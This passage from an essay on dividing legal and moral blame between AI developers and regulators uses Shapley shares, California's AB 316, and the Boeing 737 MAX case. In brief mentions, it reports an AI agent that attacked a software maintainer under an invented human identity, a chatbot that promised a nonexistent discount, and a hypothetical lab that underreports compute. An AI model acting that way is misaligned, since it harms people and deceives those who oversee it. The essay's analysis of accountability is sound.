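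Ferey and Dehez argue that a court may split the remainder equally or unequally, as long as each party's total payment is at least the harm it would have caused alone and no more than the harm its participation added. Here the firm could fairly pay anything from 20 to 100 and the rule-maker anything from 0 to 80. A court can choose within those ranges by giving more weight to whoever behaved worse, as the judges did when they charged the hospital trust with 75% of the cost of the amputation.

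The firm's lobbying is a reason to depart from equal weights. If an inquiry attributes half of the rule's weakness to the lobbying, half of the rule-maker's 40 moves to the firm, and the shares become 80 for the firm and 20 for the rule-maker. The averaging method can't supply the figure of one-half, so the inquiry has to reach it by studying letters, meetings and votes. The shares also depend on how the events are divided into contributions. Suppose we count the unsafe release, the lobbying and the legislature's decision as three separate contributions, and the extra 80 needed all three. Each then takes a third of the 80, so the firm, which made two of them, ends up with about 73 and the legislature with about 27.

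### Why these shares don't measure blame

The numbers 100, 20 and 0 describe what would have happened in different circumstances, not what anyone knew or how easily anyone could have acted better. If we replace the weak rule with a power failure that disables a hospital's backup system, the power failure gets a share of 40, although nobody would blame it. A rule-maker could likewise have a share of 40 and no blame if the firm had hidden the danger from it. The firm's share would stay at 60 whether it released the model knowing it was dangerous or after a supplier had deceived it.

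The method is also awkward to apply to rules that lead to harm by changing a firm's incentives. In the hospital case, skipping the training leaves outsiders with $40 million in expected harm whether or not a threshold exists. If the lab's contribution is the act of skipping, the threshold adds no harm and the method assigns the whole $40 million to the lab. But without the threshold, the lab would have run the training. If we instead count the lab's contribution as its readiness to skip training whenever that is profitable, the harm requires both this readiness and the threshold, so the method assigns $20 million to each.

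Dividing responsibility between a developer and a rule-maker requires deciding whether to trace harm back through the developer's free choice to the rule that encouraged it, a question on which Hart and Honoré disagreed with Feinberg. Someone who has answered that question can use the Shapley value to calculate each party's share consistently. A developer that cites its calculated share as proof that it deserves little blame has already assumed an answer to that question.

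### Blaming the model

Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a developer can't divide responsibility with the AI itself in a civil case by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The same rule applies to anyone who modified or used the system. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers the hospital lab.

In its May 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no sign that anyone had used this defence in California and doubted that it would have worked. Air Canada had tried a similar defence in Canada after its website's chatbot promised a customer a discount that didn't exist. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. TechNet, an industry group, warned that AB 316 risked making companies strictly liable for any harm linked to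 AI. The committee replied that the bill doesn't change the basis of liability. This seems right, because a victim still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong.

AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The hospital lab could argue that the gang planned the attack, that the hospital had no working backups, or that the extra training wouldn't have made the model refuse. It could also try to assign fault to the legislature, though probably without success.

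A developer may be able to use evidence about foreseeability to revive part of the barred argument that "the model did it", by claiming that no careful developer would have expected the model to do it. Courts will have to separate these two claims. The distinction is sensible because only the claim about foreseeability requires the developer to account for its own conduct, by explaining which tests it ran and what they showed.

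The law bars a defence, so it also helps only if the victim can find someone to sue. Nguyen and colleagues examined a 2026 incident in which an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source AI system, attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent worked under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

### Many hands

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for what a large organisation does, even when everyone involved is known. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He wanted to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have done, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively. An adviser can still be responsible for their advice even if a superior made the final decision.

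California's legislature has 120 members. Suppose a staff member drafted the clause that counts later training toward the threshold, a committee chair read an email warning that it might discourage safety work, and the other members voted after reading a two-page summary. Under Thompson's method, the chair would bear most of the blame, which seems fair, and could not avoid it by pointing to the other 119 votes.

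The main objection is that this method can leave nobody to answer for a serious failure. If three staff members had each received one-third of the warning and none could have understood it alone, each might have a good excuse, even though the legislature as a body had all the information it needed. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* case had a similar gap in responsibility. Blaming whoever organised the work so badly can sometimes fill the gap, but that person may have retired or inherited the arrangement too, so the earlier argument for also blaming organisations still holds. Nguyen and colleagues add that such gaps aren't always accidental, because some organisations benefit from keeping it unclear who is in charge.

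Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, thought that looking for the guilty party often misses what matters. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, she discussed injustices that result from many people following accepted rules, such as the poor conditions in factories that make cheap clothes. Shoppers, brands and factory owners all help sustain this system, often without doing anything blameworthy. Young argued that they share a forward-looking responsibility to change it, and that those with more power to do so should do more.

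On Young's view, everyone who helps keep the counting rule in place would have a responsibility to act, even if nobody had been proven at fault. Legislators could amend the rule, labs could publish examples of how it affects their training plans, and the hospitals that buy AI models could ask whether the seller had dropped any safety work.

In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who has a responsibility to help fix an injustice and does nothing for years must eventually become blameworthy. Otherwise they could postpone the duty forever without having failed in it. Nussbaum is right, and her point matters for developers because a lab that has just hurt people may prefer to talk about improving the rules together, which lets it avoid explaining what it did. Young's view is most useful as an added duty to fix the rule, and becomes harmful when it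 replaces the demand for an explanation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft show how these ideas work when both a company and its regulator fail. Airlines began flying the MAX in 2017. Boeing sold it as an update of an older aircraft that would need little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether pilots who already flew the 737 could take a short computer course or would need sessions in a full flight simulator, which cost airlines far more.

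Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA imposed one. Southwest's first order was for 150 MAX aircraft, so that order alone would have cost Boeing $150 million in discounts.

The aircraft also had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to the lower speeds flown soon after take-off. According to the Justice Department, Boeing deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the system. The group therefore relied on incomplete and inaccurate information when it decided to require only the computer course.

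MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that this contradicted both an FAA requirement and long-standing engineering practice. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, the sensor failed and wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS then pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't counteract it.

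The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. Under a program that began in 2005, approved manufacturers choose and pay the employees who check designs on the agency's behalf. This arrangement helps explain how a system that relied on one sensor passed certification. It explains less about the training decision, which the FAA made itself after Boeing misled it.

### Findings on Boeing and the FAA

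The House Transportation Committee investigated the 737 MAX crashes for 18 months and blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report said that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. But Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty to misleading the FAA, so that charge doesn't depend on the report.

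The FAA's poor oversight and Boeing's deception were each serious in their own right. Treating blame as a fixed sum would badly distort this case, because blaming either party more would mean blaming the other less. Boeing also couldn't use the FAA's ignorance as an excuse after helping to cause it, just as the kidnapper couldn't excuse himself by citing his own demand.

The FAA is more to blame for the Ethiopian Airlines crash than for the earlier Lion Air crash. Before the Lion Air crash, it had a partial excuse for the training decision, because Boeing had misled it. Afterwards, it knew about MCAS, and in December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later. The FAA's greater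 blame for the second crash does not reduce Boeing's, because Boeing had even more information by then.

Nobody can calculate reliable causal shares, but the method shows which facts would matter. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had been honest about MCAS, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented both crashes. If so, weak oversight alone would have done no harm, and Boeing's share is at least half. How far it exceeds half depends on the chance that a stricter FAA would have discovered the truth anyway. An 80% chance gives Boeing 60% and the FAA 40%, as in the earlier example, while a 50% chance gives them 75% and 25%. Cassell represents one side, though the trial judge did rule that the people who died were victims of Boeing's crime.

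### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million fine, and complied with anti-fraud laws for three years, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max*. In May 2024, the department decided that Boeing had broken this agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

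In May 2025, after President Trump took office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a new $243.6 million fine and another $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety. He had earlier said that Boeing's crime might be the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports.

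A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing on March 31, 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused in May to hear the families' case again. Boeing has therefore paid heavily, but neither the company nor any individual has been convicted over the crashes. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot. His lawyers told the jury that he was a scapegoat, and it acquitted him in 2022. Critics of Thompson's method would expect this result when many people each hold part of the relevant information.

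Boeing alone pays into the two victims' funds that the Justice Department negotiated. The funds total $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, or an average of about $2.7 million for each person killed. Families have also sued the company. In August 2026, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). These payments show who could be made to pay, but they are little evidence of how much of the fault was the FAA's.

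The government came closer to what Young had in mind in December 2020, when Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

### What carries over to AI

AI regulators depend on developers for information at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing. California's position is in some ways weaker, because developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. A developer there therefore can't claim, as Boeing could, that a public body had certified its product. If the model hurts people, critics can't blame the state for approving it, but they can ask why the state had no power to examine it before release.

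Boeing also created part of its own incentive. The FAA's training rules made disclosure expensive, and Boeing made it more expensive by agreeing to the $1 million discount. An AI developer could put itself in the same position by promising a customer a refund if a new model triggers extra safety duties. It couldn't then fairly blame the legislature for the whole cost of compliance.

Delegated certification offers a lesson for the plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who work alongside a firm's engineers can learn things that an outside regulator would miss, but they need protection from the firm. Years after the crashes, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that, according to Newsmax, included interfering with safety officials' independence. A lab that can choose, pay and dismiss its own evaluators could put similar pressure on them.

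The comparison with Boeing is limited because Boeing was charged with fraud for its deception, while the hospital lab did not lie about its compute. A closer match would be a lab that ran its safety training, crossed the threshold and reported a lower total, or one that hid a dangerous test result to avoid a costly duty.

Aviation regulators could also stop the harm in a way that AI regulators often can't. After the second crash, they grounded the MAX worldwide until Boeing had redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model whose weights it has published.

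Causation will usually be harder to establish as well. The two aircraft had the same design and failed in the same way within five months, and investigators could read the false sensor signals from the flight recorders. In the hospital case, a gang chose to misuse the model. Investigators might learn from the lab's logs what the gang asked for, but not whether a model with one more round of training would have refused, or whether the gang would then have found another model. Any estimate of the harm the firm would have caused under a better rule, which was 20 in the worked example, would be little more than a guess.
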